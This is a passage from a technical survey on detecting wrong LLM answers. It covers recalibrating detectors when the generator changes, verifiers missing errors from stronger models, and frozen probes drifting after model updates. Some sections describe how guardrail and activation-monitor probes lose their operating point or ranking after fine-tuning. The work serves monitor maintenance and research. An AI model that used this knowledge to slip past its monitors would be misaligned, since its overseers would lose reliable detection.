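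A program's text and specification determine whether it is correct, so a detector could in principle work this out by reasoning, though in practice the gain may be modest. When Campos and colleagues let gpt-oss reason before judging 498 programs, using about 1,100 tokens per program, its balanced accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.8% and its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.73.

Reasoning helps even less with an obscure fact that neither the generator nor the detector has learned, so the system has to look it up. Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B source material containing the correct answers to questions it had confidently got wrong, and asked again. The sources fixed 57.3% of the errors, not counting corrections that came from the change of format alone. The model still got 32.0% of the answers wrong, so a system that looks up a source also has to check that the new answer agrees with the source.

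## When the answers come from a different generator

A developer who replaces the generator may want to keep the old detector, because new labels take time and money to collect. The new generator may be right more or less often than the old one, which makes the detector's probabilities too low or too high. Its errors may also look different from those the detector learned to recognize. A formula can adjust the probabilities for the new rate of correct answers, but detecting unfamiliar errors usually requires new labels.

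### When only the base rate moves

Suppose that the new generator's right answers look just like the old generator's right answers to the detector, and that the same is true of the wrong answers. Each score then carries the same evidence as before, and only the starting odds have changed. If π is the old base rate and π′ the new one, the corrected odds that an answer is right are

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

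where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. The correction for balanced training sets is a special case, with π equal to one half.

A calibrated score of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4. If the old generator was right 60% of the time and the new one is right 80% of the time, the base odds rise from 1.5 to 4, a factor of 2.67. Multiplying the score's odds by this factor gives corrected odds of 10.7, or a probability of about 0.91. If the new generator is right only 40% of the time, the factor is 0.44 and the corrected probability is 0.64.

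The correction doesn't change the ranking of the answers, but the threshold must change. To release only answers with at least an 85% chance of being right, the operator should lower the threshold on the old scores from 0.85 to 0.68 for the better generator and raise it to 0.93 for the worse one. Leaving it at 0.85 would withhold answers from the better generator with up to a 94% chance of being right and release answers from the worse one with only a 72% chance.

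The developer needs an estimate of π′, which takes far fewer labels than training a detector. With 100 labeled answers from a generator that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is 4 percentage points. The developer can also estimate π′ without labels, from the share of answers the detector releases. Suppose the detector releases 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. It then releases a share 0.9π′ + 0.2(1 − π′) of all answers, so if it releases 76% of the new generator's answers, π′ is 80%. This estimate depends on the assumption that the new errors look like the old ones.

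### Why a better generator may not make released answers safer

A new, more accurate generator may not lower the selective risk if its errors are harder to detect. In the invented example below, the detector releases 90% of correct answers from both generators. It catches 80% of the old generator's errors and either 80% or 50% of the new one's.

| Per 100 questions | Old generator, 80% of errors caught | New generator, 80% caught | New generator, 50% caught |
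|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers generated | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers released | 54 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong answers released | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Coverage | 62% | 76% | 82% |
| Selective risk | 12.9% | 5.3% | 12.2% |

If the detector catches only half of the new errors, users get many more answers, each about as likely to be wrong as before, so they see 10 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 8. The label-free estimate also fails, because a release rate of 82% would give an estimated generator accuracy of 89%.

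As before, let u be the share of right answers that the detector releases and w the share of wrong ones. The ratio of wrong to right answers among those released is

(w/u) × (1 − π)/π

If u stays the same, selective risk therefore rises whenever w grows by a larger factor than the odds of a right answer. In the example, those odds grow by a factor of 2.67, so the risk would rise if the detector released more than 53% of the wrong answers.

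### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how w changes. It tested 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o, each as both a generator and a verifier, on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. Each generator answered every question 64 times. The verifiers then judged a sample of eight answers per question, half of them correct where possible, by writing out their reasoning and giving a verdict.

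As the generators got stronger, the verifiers caught a much smaller share of errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, so the share of errors it accepted rose from 32% to 83%, a factor of 2.6. For most pairs of models, the verifier already accepted a high share of correct solutions, and this share rose slightly as the generator got stronger. By the formula above, with u held fixed, a generator would have to improve from 50% to about 72% accuracy just to keep the selective risk the same.

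Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on problems that all of them had got wrong at least once, and found no consistent relation between difficulty and error detection. The difference between generators is therefore probably not explained by strong generators making mistakes only on hard problems. Difficulty mainly affected right answers, which the verifiers rejected more often on hard problems. A verifier often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so its own mistake can make it reject a correct solution. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

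Nor does the result depend on the Qwen models, since the pattern held for nearly all verifiers and in all three subjects.

Grading mistakes could explain a little of the drop. If the grader marks 3% of right answers wrong, then 2% of the answers marked wrong would actually be right for a generator with 40% accuracy, and 21% for one with 90% accuracy. Even if the verifier accepted all of that 21%, the true rejection rate for Qwen3-32B's errors would be about 22% instead of 17%, still far below 68%.

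Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak generators make errors that are visible on the surface, such as contradicting an earlier line. A strong generator might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound. When the researchers had a language model search the solutions for surface errors, it found fewer in those from stronger generators.

A weaker generator can gain more from a verifier. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's success rate was 10.3 percentage points below that of Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions of both, the gap fell to 2.5 points. Strong generators made limited gains in mathematics even with a stronger verifier. Neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised their success rate by more than about 10 points at any level of difficulty.

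### How long a trained judge stays useful

Zhou and colleagues prompted their verifiers without training them, so they did not test whether a detector could learn to recognize the new errors. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pairwise judges, which read a question and two answers and pick the better one. Every pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same generator, so neither the base rate nor an ability to recognize hard questions could affect the results. A pairwise judge isn't enough on its own for deciding when to abstain, because it picks a winner even when both answers are wrong.

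The weak generators, mostly older, solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and the strong ones solved 42% to 50%. Singh and colleagues trained some judges on pairs of answers from weak generators and others on pairs from strong ones. Each training set had 70,000 pairs and used the same questions. They used three base models and three training methods. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the right answer in both orders, so independent coin flips would score 25%.

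All nine judges trained on weak generators did worse on strong generators' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points on new questions. Training on weak generators' answers did not necessarily cause the drop, because the untrained base models also did worse on strong generators' answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong generators' errors are harder to recognize.

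Retraining on strong generators' answers improved all nine judges, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The largest gain was for Ministral-8B when its training combined examples of good judgments with preference training. After retraining, eight of the nine judges were more accurate on strong generators' answers than on weak ones. Strong generators' errors are therefore not inherently harder for a judge to recognize if its training data includes similar errors.

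A developer can also update an old judge instead of training a new one. The table below shows how accurately judges trained with direct preference optimization evaluate strong generators' answers to new questions.

| Base model | Untrained | Trained on weak generators | Then updated on strong generators | Trained only on strong generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
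| Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 38.0% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Updating the judges closed about half of the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, a sixth for Mistral-24B and none for Ministral-8B. The updated judges had about 1,000 training steps on the new answers, compared with 2,800 for the judges trained from scratch, so a longer update might have worked better. A setting that let the judges change more during the update raised Llama-3.1-8B to 38.4%, but left the other two less accurate than before.

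A judge trained on old generators is still quite useful on new ones. Training a Ministral-8B judge on weak generators raised its accuracy on strong generators' answers by almost 26 points, and training it on strong generators instead raised it by only 4 points more. Retrained judges also remained usable on old generators, with accuracy between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of judges trained on those generators.

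The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam that depends more on knowledge. Judges trained on weak generators lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong generators' answers, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. New questions could lower a judge's score more than a new generator did. Mistral-24B, trained on strong generators as in the table, scored 79.1% on new answers to its training questions and 69.7% on answers to new questions.

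### One detector for many generators

If detectors do worse on unfamiliar errors, training them on answers from many generators might help by leaving fewer errors unfamiliar. Xiao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on answers from eight generators in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each training example included the generator's name, the question, the full response and a correctness label. For comparison, they trained separate detectors, each on about 10,000 labeled answers from a single generator.

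On the eight generators' answers to new MMLU questions, the general detector had a higher AUROC than the separate detectors for every generator, by 0.041 on average. The harder test used two generators whose answers were not in the general detector's training data.

| | Phi-3-mini: AUROC | Calibration error | Qwen3-32B: AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own P(True) | 0.643 | 0.042 | 0.861 | 0.074 |
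| Detector trained on that generator | 0.853 | 0.026 | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| General detector, generator unseen | 0.876 | 0.017 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

The general detector ranked Phi-3-mini's answers better than a detector trained on them, and it matched the detector trained on Qwen3-32B's answers. It was also well calibrated for both without any correction. Part of its advantage may come from having eight times as many training labels as each separate detector, so the comparison does not show that variety alone made the difference. Either way, a developer who already has labels from old generators can gain as much by pooling them as by collecting 10,000 new ones.

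The general detector also improved abstention. At a selective risk of 5%, it allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence and 10.8% more than a detector trained on one generator. Llama3-70B was one of the eight training generators, so this result does not test transfer to an unseen generator.

### Does a model know more about its own answers?

A detector for many generators would be at a disadvantage if each model had information about its own mistakes that other models lacked. Xiao and colleagues looked for such information by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own correctness and each other's. When the detector could read the answer, Qwen2.5-72B was the better predictor for both models. This is probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself, as it scored 83.5% on MMLU, compared with 78.3% for Llama3-70B.

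Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with the question alone to remove that advantage. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2%. This comparison is weak evidence, because always predicting that Llama would succeed would also have been about 78% accurate. The test with answers is more convincing, but it shows only that knowing the subject matters more than any private knowledge, and doesn't rule out that such knowledge exists.

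To test what the general detector learned from, Xiao and colleagues showed it the question and the chosen letter without the rest of the response. Its accuracy was 7 points higher than with the question alone, compared with a gain of 4 points for a detector trained on one generator. Training on several generators therefore seems to help the detector use its own knowledge to judge an answer. With only the question, the general detector was still 2 points more accurate than the single-generator detectors, so the generators must tend to get many of the same questions wrong.

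Including the full response improved the detector further, so it also learned from how answers were worded and explained. The generator's name mattered less. When Xiao and colleagues removed it from the version given only the answer letter, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, but AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. A detector trained on one generator with the same input had an AUROC of 0.810.

Changing the dataset hurt the detector's calibration more than changing the generator did, but it did not make the detector worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The general detector trained on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.896 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.895 for a detector trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Fitting a correction curve on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or about 700 labeled answers, reduced the error to 0.031.

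Developers who can't train a detector can still use a generator's record by showing examples from it to another model. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B five similar questions from that record, with the generator's answers and their labels, before asking it to judge a new answer. On Gemma3-27B's answers, this raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796. A developer who switched generators would only need to replace the examples. But the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter detector reached 0.865 and took about 0.125 seconds per answer instead of 2.6. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained nothing from the examples.

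### Another model's text and another model's hidden states

Xiao and colleagues' detector reads text, so it can check the output of any generator. A detector that uses hidden states can also check another generator's text if its own model reads that text first. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues tested this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) with five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained detectors to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Each detector consisted of a linear layer on the model's hidden states and a LoRA adapter in the layers below.

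When a detector's model read text written by one of the other four models, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on its own text. A detector built on Mistral-Small-24B also did about equally well, within 0.02, whether it was trained on Mistral's own answers or on those of Llama-3.1-8B. Reusing labelled text saves money, because Obeso and colleagues needed a strong language model with web search to label it. That model caught 80.6% of deliberately inserted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged details.

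Detectors built on larger models did better on text from every generator, although they also had more trained weights. All the detectors did better on text from small generators than on text from large ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large generator may state true facts that a smaller detector hasn't learned, which the detector then wrongly flags as false. The verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' tests made the opposite mistake, accepting too many of the strong generators' errors.

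Moving the probe itself to another model is different, because its weights apply to specific positions in the hidden state, and the number in a given position doesn't have the same meaning in every model. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and correctness affected the first in model A and the second in model B. A's probe would have weights (1, 0). It would work on any text that A processes, but on B's hidden states it would use the wrong number.

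Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and the signal lies along a direction that combines many of them. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64. If B's signal lay in an unrelated direction, A's probe would detect almost none of it.

A pilot experiment in *CHORD* confirmed that an error detector trained on one model's hidden states fails on another's. The detector, a small neural network, had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 across five pairs of models, which is about chance.

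The pilot also took 5,000 questions with each model's own answers and found each example's ten nearest neighbors in the model's hidden states. Only 3% to 11% of the neighbors were the same in two models. Rotating the hidden states or reordering their numbers would not change which examples are neighbors, so the models must also organize the examples differently. Some of the difference probably comes from the answers, which the two models wrote separately. Still, random overlap would be only 0.2%, so the models do share some structure that a detector could use.

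### Hidden-state and attention detectors built to transfer

*CHORD* tries to use that shared structure by looking at relations within one model's hidden states. It splits each hidden state from several layers and tokens into blocks. For every pair of blocks, it computes how far apart they are in the model and how similar their contents are. A neural network combines the blocks and these relations into one probability. Even a simple version with fixed formulas for the relations raised AUROC across models to 0.69–0.73.

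*CHORD*'s full method also simulates a change of generator during training. At each step, it holds out one of the training models and favors updates that improve detection on that model. In the main test, the target model came from a family absent from the training data. Averaged over seven benchmarks, AUROC was 0.79 to 0.83 for six Llama and Qwen models. Older hidden-state detectors scored about 0.5, and the best methods that need no training scored 0.71 to 0.74. Without the simulation step, *CHORD*'s AUROC on the three Llama models fell by 0.07 to 0.08.

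These figures may overstate how well the method would choose which answers to release, because its labels count refusals as correct.

In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) use attention maps instead of hidden states. An attention map records how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and each attention head in a model produces one. Heads at the same position can have different roles in different models. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers with 32 heads each, but when Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured a feature linked to false statements in each model's 1,024 heads, the values at matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04.

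Swapping two attention heads within a layer, together with the weights that process their outputs, doesn't change the model's computation. Bar-Shalom and colleagues therefore designed a detector whose score doesn't depend on the order of the heads. They treated the order of layers similarly, but only as an approximation, because it does affect the computation. The detector also takes the generator's token probabilities as input.

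In one study, researchers trained a detector on answers from five models and tested it on answers from a sixth, repeating this with each of the six as the test model. The detector's task was to find false or unsupported parts of answers that were based on a supplied text.

| Method | Average AUROC on the held-out model |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.514 |
| Attention feature, after matching up the heads | 0.571 |
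| Similar detector that depends on the order of heads and layers | 0.587 |
| Token probabilities | 0.598 |
| *LEMON*, better version | 0.694 |

The hidden-state probe was again close to chance. Comparison with the order-dependent detector suggests that most of *LEMON*'s gain comes from ignoring order. *LEMON*'s detector also worked on new kinds of question, with an average AUROC of 0.677 on ten combinations of unseen model and dataset, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities. Each of those tests had at most 100 examples, so only the average is informative.

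*LEMON* can score an answer while the generator is still writing it, which adds 6% to 8% to the time per token. Stopping an answer when an error became likely gave an area under the risk–coverage curve of 8.9, lower than the 12.3 from token probabilities (both areas are multiplied by 100). An AUROC of 0.69 is still weak for a system that must meet a strict risk target.

Neither method was compared with a detector that reads the text, like the one from Xiao and colleagues. This comparison is the most important missing test, because such a detector already transfers between generators and needs no access to their internals. *LEMON*'s clearest advantage is not having to run a second large model.

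### Strength, style, family and task

Xiao and colleagues' detector did as well on Qwen3-32B's answers as one trained on them, which seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-32B's errors are very hard to catch. Part of the explanation is that Xiao and colleagues used pooled AUROC, which a detector can raise by recognizing hard questions. Singh and colleagues compared two answers to the same question and found a consistent drop in performance. A pooled AUROC can therefore stay high after a change of generator even if the detector has become worse at recognizing wrong answers.

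The training data differed too. Singh and colleagues' older judges were trained only on answers from weak generators, whereas the general detector was trained on answers from models with as many as 72 billion parameters. A new 32-billion-parameter model was therefore less of a departure from its training data.

The kind of task also matters. On an exam such as MMLU, a detector that can answer the question correctly can reject a wrong answer, however persuasive the generator's explanation is. In a long derivation, the detector has to find the mistake, and mistakes by strong generators are harder to spot. This fits the smaller losses that Singh and colleagues measured on MMLU-Pro.

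A new model family is a serious problem only for detectors tied to one model's internals. Detectors that read text seem little affected by differences in style between families, judging by Obeso and colleagues' small performance losses and the general detector's results on Phi-3-mini. Style could still hurt a detector trained on a single generator, since it partly learns how that generator words its right and wrong answers.

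| What changed | What usually suffers | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with similar errors | Probabilities and threshold | Estimate the new base rate and recalibrate |
| Strength, on reasoning tasks | Detection of wrong answers | Retrain on the new generator's answers |
| Family or style, with a text-reading detector | Usually little | Check on a labeled sample |
| Family, with a hidden-state probe | Everything | Train a new probe, or have the old model read the text |
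| Task | Probabilities, and sometimes the ranking | Add labels from the new task |

A developer usually doesn't know in advance which of these applies, and overall accuracy on a labeled sample won't show which one does. The sample should be large enough to estimate separately how many right answers and how many wrong answers the detector releases. If a generator is right 80% of the time, 300 labeled answers include about 60 errors. If the detector catches half of those errors, the estimated catch rate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so the developer could easily notice that the catch rate had fallen from 80% to 50%. If the generator is right 95% of the time, finding 60 errors takes about 1,200 labels.

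## When the same generator is updated

Developers often compress a generator to cut its running costs, fine-tune it on new examples, or replace it with a newer release. A frozen detector, one that keeps its old weights and threshold, may then stop working properly. The updated generator answers some questions differently, which changes which questions it gets right. Its hidden states also change, so a probe receives inputs unlike those in its training data. The scale of the probe's scores can then shift, and a score of 0.8 may no longer correspond to the same error rate. A text-only detector with its own weights still gives the same text the same score, so only the change in answers affects it.

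### Right answers that become wrong

A negative flip is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied these flips in six updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Five were ordinary updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They treated the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the new model was much stronger.

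One example is a GSM8K problem about a teacher who gives 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly gave the weekly income as $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which is the income from only 13 classes.

An improvement in average accuracy can hide many such flips. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, Qwen2 was right 999 times and Qwen2.5 1,245 times, but Qwen2.5 missed 274 of the questions that Qwen2 had answered correctly. In all five ordinary updates, 25% to 29% of the old version's right answers on MMLU-Pro became wrong. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models had to choose a letter without reasoning first and the old versions were right on only 28% to 42% of questions. On GSM8K, where the models did reason, the share of right answers that became wrong ranged from 2.6% to 23.6%.

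How hard a question was for the old version only partly predicts whether its answer will flip. On MMLU-Pro, the old version's low confidence separated flips from answers that stayed right with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.64. A detector that has mostly learned which tasks were hard for the old version could therefore miss many of the new version's errors in code.

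Sheng and Lu looked for signals that predict flips and require no retraining. Some signals, such as a version's confidence in its answer, come from one version alone. Others compare the two versions on the same text. Likelihood drift, for example, measures how much more probable the new version's answer is under the new version than under the old one. Representation drift measures the angle between the two versions' hidden states. Sheng and Lu first predicted flips from the new version's confidence, then added a second signal and measured the change in AUROC.

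| Task | AUROC of new version's confidence | Change from adding likelihood drift | Updates where drift helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 | 2 of 5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 | 4 of 5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 | 3 of 5 |
| MBPP (code) | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 | 4 of 5 |

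No signal was best in every case. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on MATH, likelihood drift did not help, but representation drift raised AUROC by 0.135. On multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence was usually enough. Combining several comparison signals rarely beat the best single one. The HumanEval results are rough because they are based on only 10 to 17 flips per update.

These tests included only questions that the old version had answered correctly, but an operator can't know which questions those are in use. Without that restriction, the AUROC of the new version's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. Confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, where going back to the old version doesn't help.

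Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version. In the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, this repaired 5 of the 17 flips on HumanEval and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or about three tasks. For Llama 3 to 3.1 on MBPP, it repaired 31% of the flips but lost as many right answers as it gained. For Qwen2 to 2.5 on GSM8K, accuracy fell by 0.3 points. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so an operator should expect to do worse. The operator would also have to keep both versions running.

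### How a threshold fails while the ranking survives

An update can also shift a probe's scores without reordering them. In this invented example, the scores are the probe's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. They are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for wrong answers and 2 for right answers. A threshold of 1.645 then releases 5% of the wrong answers.

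If the update adds 0.5 to every score, the threshold releases 12.6% of the wrong answers, those whose old score was above 1.145. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.92. The table's figures are calculated on the assumption that 60% of the generator's answers are right, before and after the update.

| Change in every score | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Coverage | Selective risk | AUROC |
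|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 44.2% | 1.6% | 27.2% | 2.4% | 0.92 |
| None | 63.9% | 5.0% | 40.3% | 5.0% | 0.92 |
| +0.5 | 80.4% | 12.6% | 53.3% | 9.5% | 0.92 |

The upward shift nearly doubles the risk, and the downward shift withholds a third of the answers that the system used to release. A developer who checked only AUROC would not notice either change. Changing the spread of the scores has a similar effect. If every score were multiplied by 1.3, the system would release 10.3% of the wrong answers, again with the same AUROC.

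### Threshold drift in guardrail probes

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured this kind of drift in 16 updates of public models. Its probes flag harmful prompts, not wrong answers, so a false alarm is a harmless prompt that scores above the threshold. In the example, this corresponds to a wrong answer that scores above the threshold.

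They trained each probe on the old version's hidden states and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they ran the same prompts through the new version. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each, which brought the total to 18 tests.

Replacing Mistral-7B's base model with its instruction-tuned version raised the false-alarm rate the most, from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, but this was its largest change in any of the 18 tests. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one, the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2. In that test, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC was almost unchanged, going from 0.978 to 0.973.

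Some updates did little harm. Four later training steps of the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models changed the false-alarm rate by between −22% and +6%. Most of the large increases followed updates to base models, but those tests also used a different input format, so the kind of update may not be the cause.

To find out what had changed, Shire and Kim tried to reproduce the new false-alarm rates from two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, their two-moment model replaces each old score x with

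new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts the share at or above the old threshold. They tested predictions recorded in advance on 63 combinations of update and layer. The modeled change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of them, compared with 73.0% for a model that used only the shift in the mean. In the 22 cases where the rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model succeeded in 17 and the simpler one in 9. Most of the damage was therefore a shift and a stretch of the scores. The model explains the change but can't forecast it, because μ₁ and σ₁ come from the updated generator.

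To correct the false-alarm rate, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new version and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine tests where they tried this, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't fully restore detection. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update.

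The stored prompts also have to be free of harmful ones. When ten of the 1,000 were high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Similarly, if a developer sets an error detector's threshold from a pool of wrong answers, a few right answers that the grader mislabeled as wrong could push the threshold far too high.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found the same pattern in a probe that predicts whether the answer to a problem is derivable, a task closer to error detection. A positive score means "derivable". After reinforcement learning, the frozen probe still had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 in ten runs, but its average score on underivable problems was between +2 and +13. Derivable problems averaged +22 to +27, so a higher threshold could still have separated most derivable problems from most underivable ones.

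### When the update damages the ranking too

Other updates do more than shift the scores. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes that detect things such as harmful requests and personal information, at six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, barely affected the probes, but fine-tuning often had a larger effect.

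| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% |

How much the probe's performance fell depended heavily on what it was meant to detect. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for personal information, but in only 8% of tests for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

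The hidden states usually still contained the information needed to predict whether an output was correct. In 42 tests, Duan retrained probes on the updated model and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Shire and Kim also tried LoRA fine-tuning, in nine runs on one Mistral model, but found a median AUROC loss of only about 0.009. They could not explain the difference from Duan's results. It may be partly because they chose the layer where each probe worked best, while Duan's figures cover all six layers. In Shire and Kim's main tests, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers.

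The content of the fine-tuning data mattered more than the amount. After 100 training steps on general instructions, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.4 times its target. On safety data, it was 21.3 times the target after 25 steps and 10.5 times after 100. Each figure comes from a single training run, but together they suggest that even a short update can raise the false-alarm rate well above its target, especially if it trains the model on the subject that the probe detects. For an error detector, such an update might be one that trains the generator to be more truthful, though neither study tested this.

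Duan's preferred repair, realignment, leaves the probe unchanged and corrects its input. The developer runs the same unlabeled text through both versions of the generator and fits a matrix A that maps the new hidden states back toward the old ones. The probe then takes Ah′ as input instead of the new hidden state h′. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70.

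Realigning a probe doesn't reliably correct its threshold. In Shire and Kim's 27 tests, the false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 when they fitted the matrix by ridge regression, and in 13 when they allowed only rotations and reflections. A developer still has to check the threshold after realigning the probe.

### Why an error detector needs new labels

Shire and Kim could reset their thresholds without new labels because a harmless prompt is still harmless after an update. But a correctness label applies to only one answer, and the new version may give a different one. If the generator used to answer "Monroe" and now answers "Jefferson", the old label of 0 is useless for judging the new answer. The developer therefore has no stored pool of the new version's wrong answers for choosing a threshold.

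The scores alone can't reliably show whether they have drifted, because a drop in accuracy can look much the same. In the earlier example, with 60% of answers right, the average score is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.40. If every score drifts down by 0.5, the average becomes 0.7 and the standard deviation stays at 1.40. If accuracy instead falls to 35% without drift, the average also becomes 0.7, with a standard deviation of 1.38.

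An operator who sees the lower average and assumes drift would lower the threshold by 0.5. If the real cause is lower accuracy, selective risk is already 12.7% at the old threshold, and lowering the threshold raises it to 22.6%.

*Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission cited by Shire and Kim, studied this problem in actual error detectors. Its probes predict the errors of a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. According to Shire and Kim, further training of the model mostly shifted the probes' scores, so the rankings survived but the probabilities became miscalibrated. When all the scores shift together, the submission corrects them by re-centering on unlabeled inputs. But it also shows that no correction computed from unlabeled scores alone can be calibrated for every update.

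*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes how two common label-free corrections fail. It tested a probe, which judges whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer, on a new benchmark. The probe's accuracy was 13.8% at the old threshold and 86.8% at one chosen for the new data. The data had changed rather than the model, but the same reasoning applies to an update. The first correction, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a positive constant, so it cannot move a probability across 0.5. The second is the previous section's label-free estimate of the base rate, which is misleading when the threshold has failed. In the example with a shift of +0.5, the release rate rises from 40.3% to 53.3%, so the estimate would put the generator's accuracy at 82%, although it is still 60%.

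Correcting a predictor with the true base rate may not be enough to calibrate it for a new generator. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) applied a frozen predictor of success and failure to coding agents it had not been trained on. Differences between agents were mostly small, but calibration errors persisted for GPT-5-mini's successes and Claude Opus 4.6's failures after a correction that used the true base rates. These were new agents rather than updates of old ones, but they show why a predictor that does well on average still needs to be checked on each system.

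### Fine-tuning can make errors easier to detect

Updating a generator can make its errors easier to detect. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on question-answering datasets and tested seven detectors that need no training. With LoRA and two related methods, accuracy rose by at most 6.1 percentage points, but some detectors improved by more. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.815 to between 0.853 and 0.869, while the AUROC of the average entropy of the model's token probabilities fell slightly, from 0.846 to between 0.820 and 0.830.

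Detectors that compare repeated samples tended to improve more when answer lengths were more uniform. Uniform lengths may make factual disagreements between samples easier to detect, but the evidence is only correlational. Asking the original models for short answers, with a few examples in the prompt, did not reproduce the gains.

Fine-tuning changed the models' hidden states, but it did not consistently make right and wrong answers easier for a linear probe to separate. Duan's retrained probes recovered nearly all their lost performance, but they classified prompts, whose labels had not changed. A retrained error detector may not do as well, because the generator's answers and errors have changed too.

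### Upkeep after an update

These results support a routine that separates drift in the scores from changes in the answers:

1. Before the update, save a set of questions with the old version's answers, their correctness labels and the detector's scores. Keep the old version available until the checks are complete.
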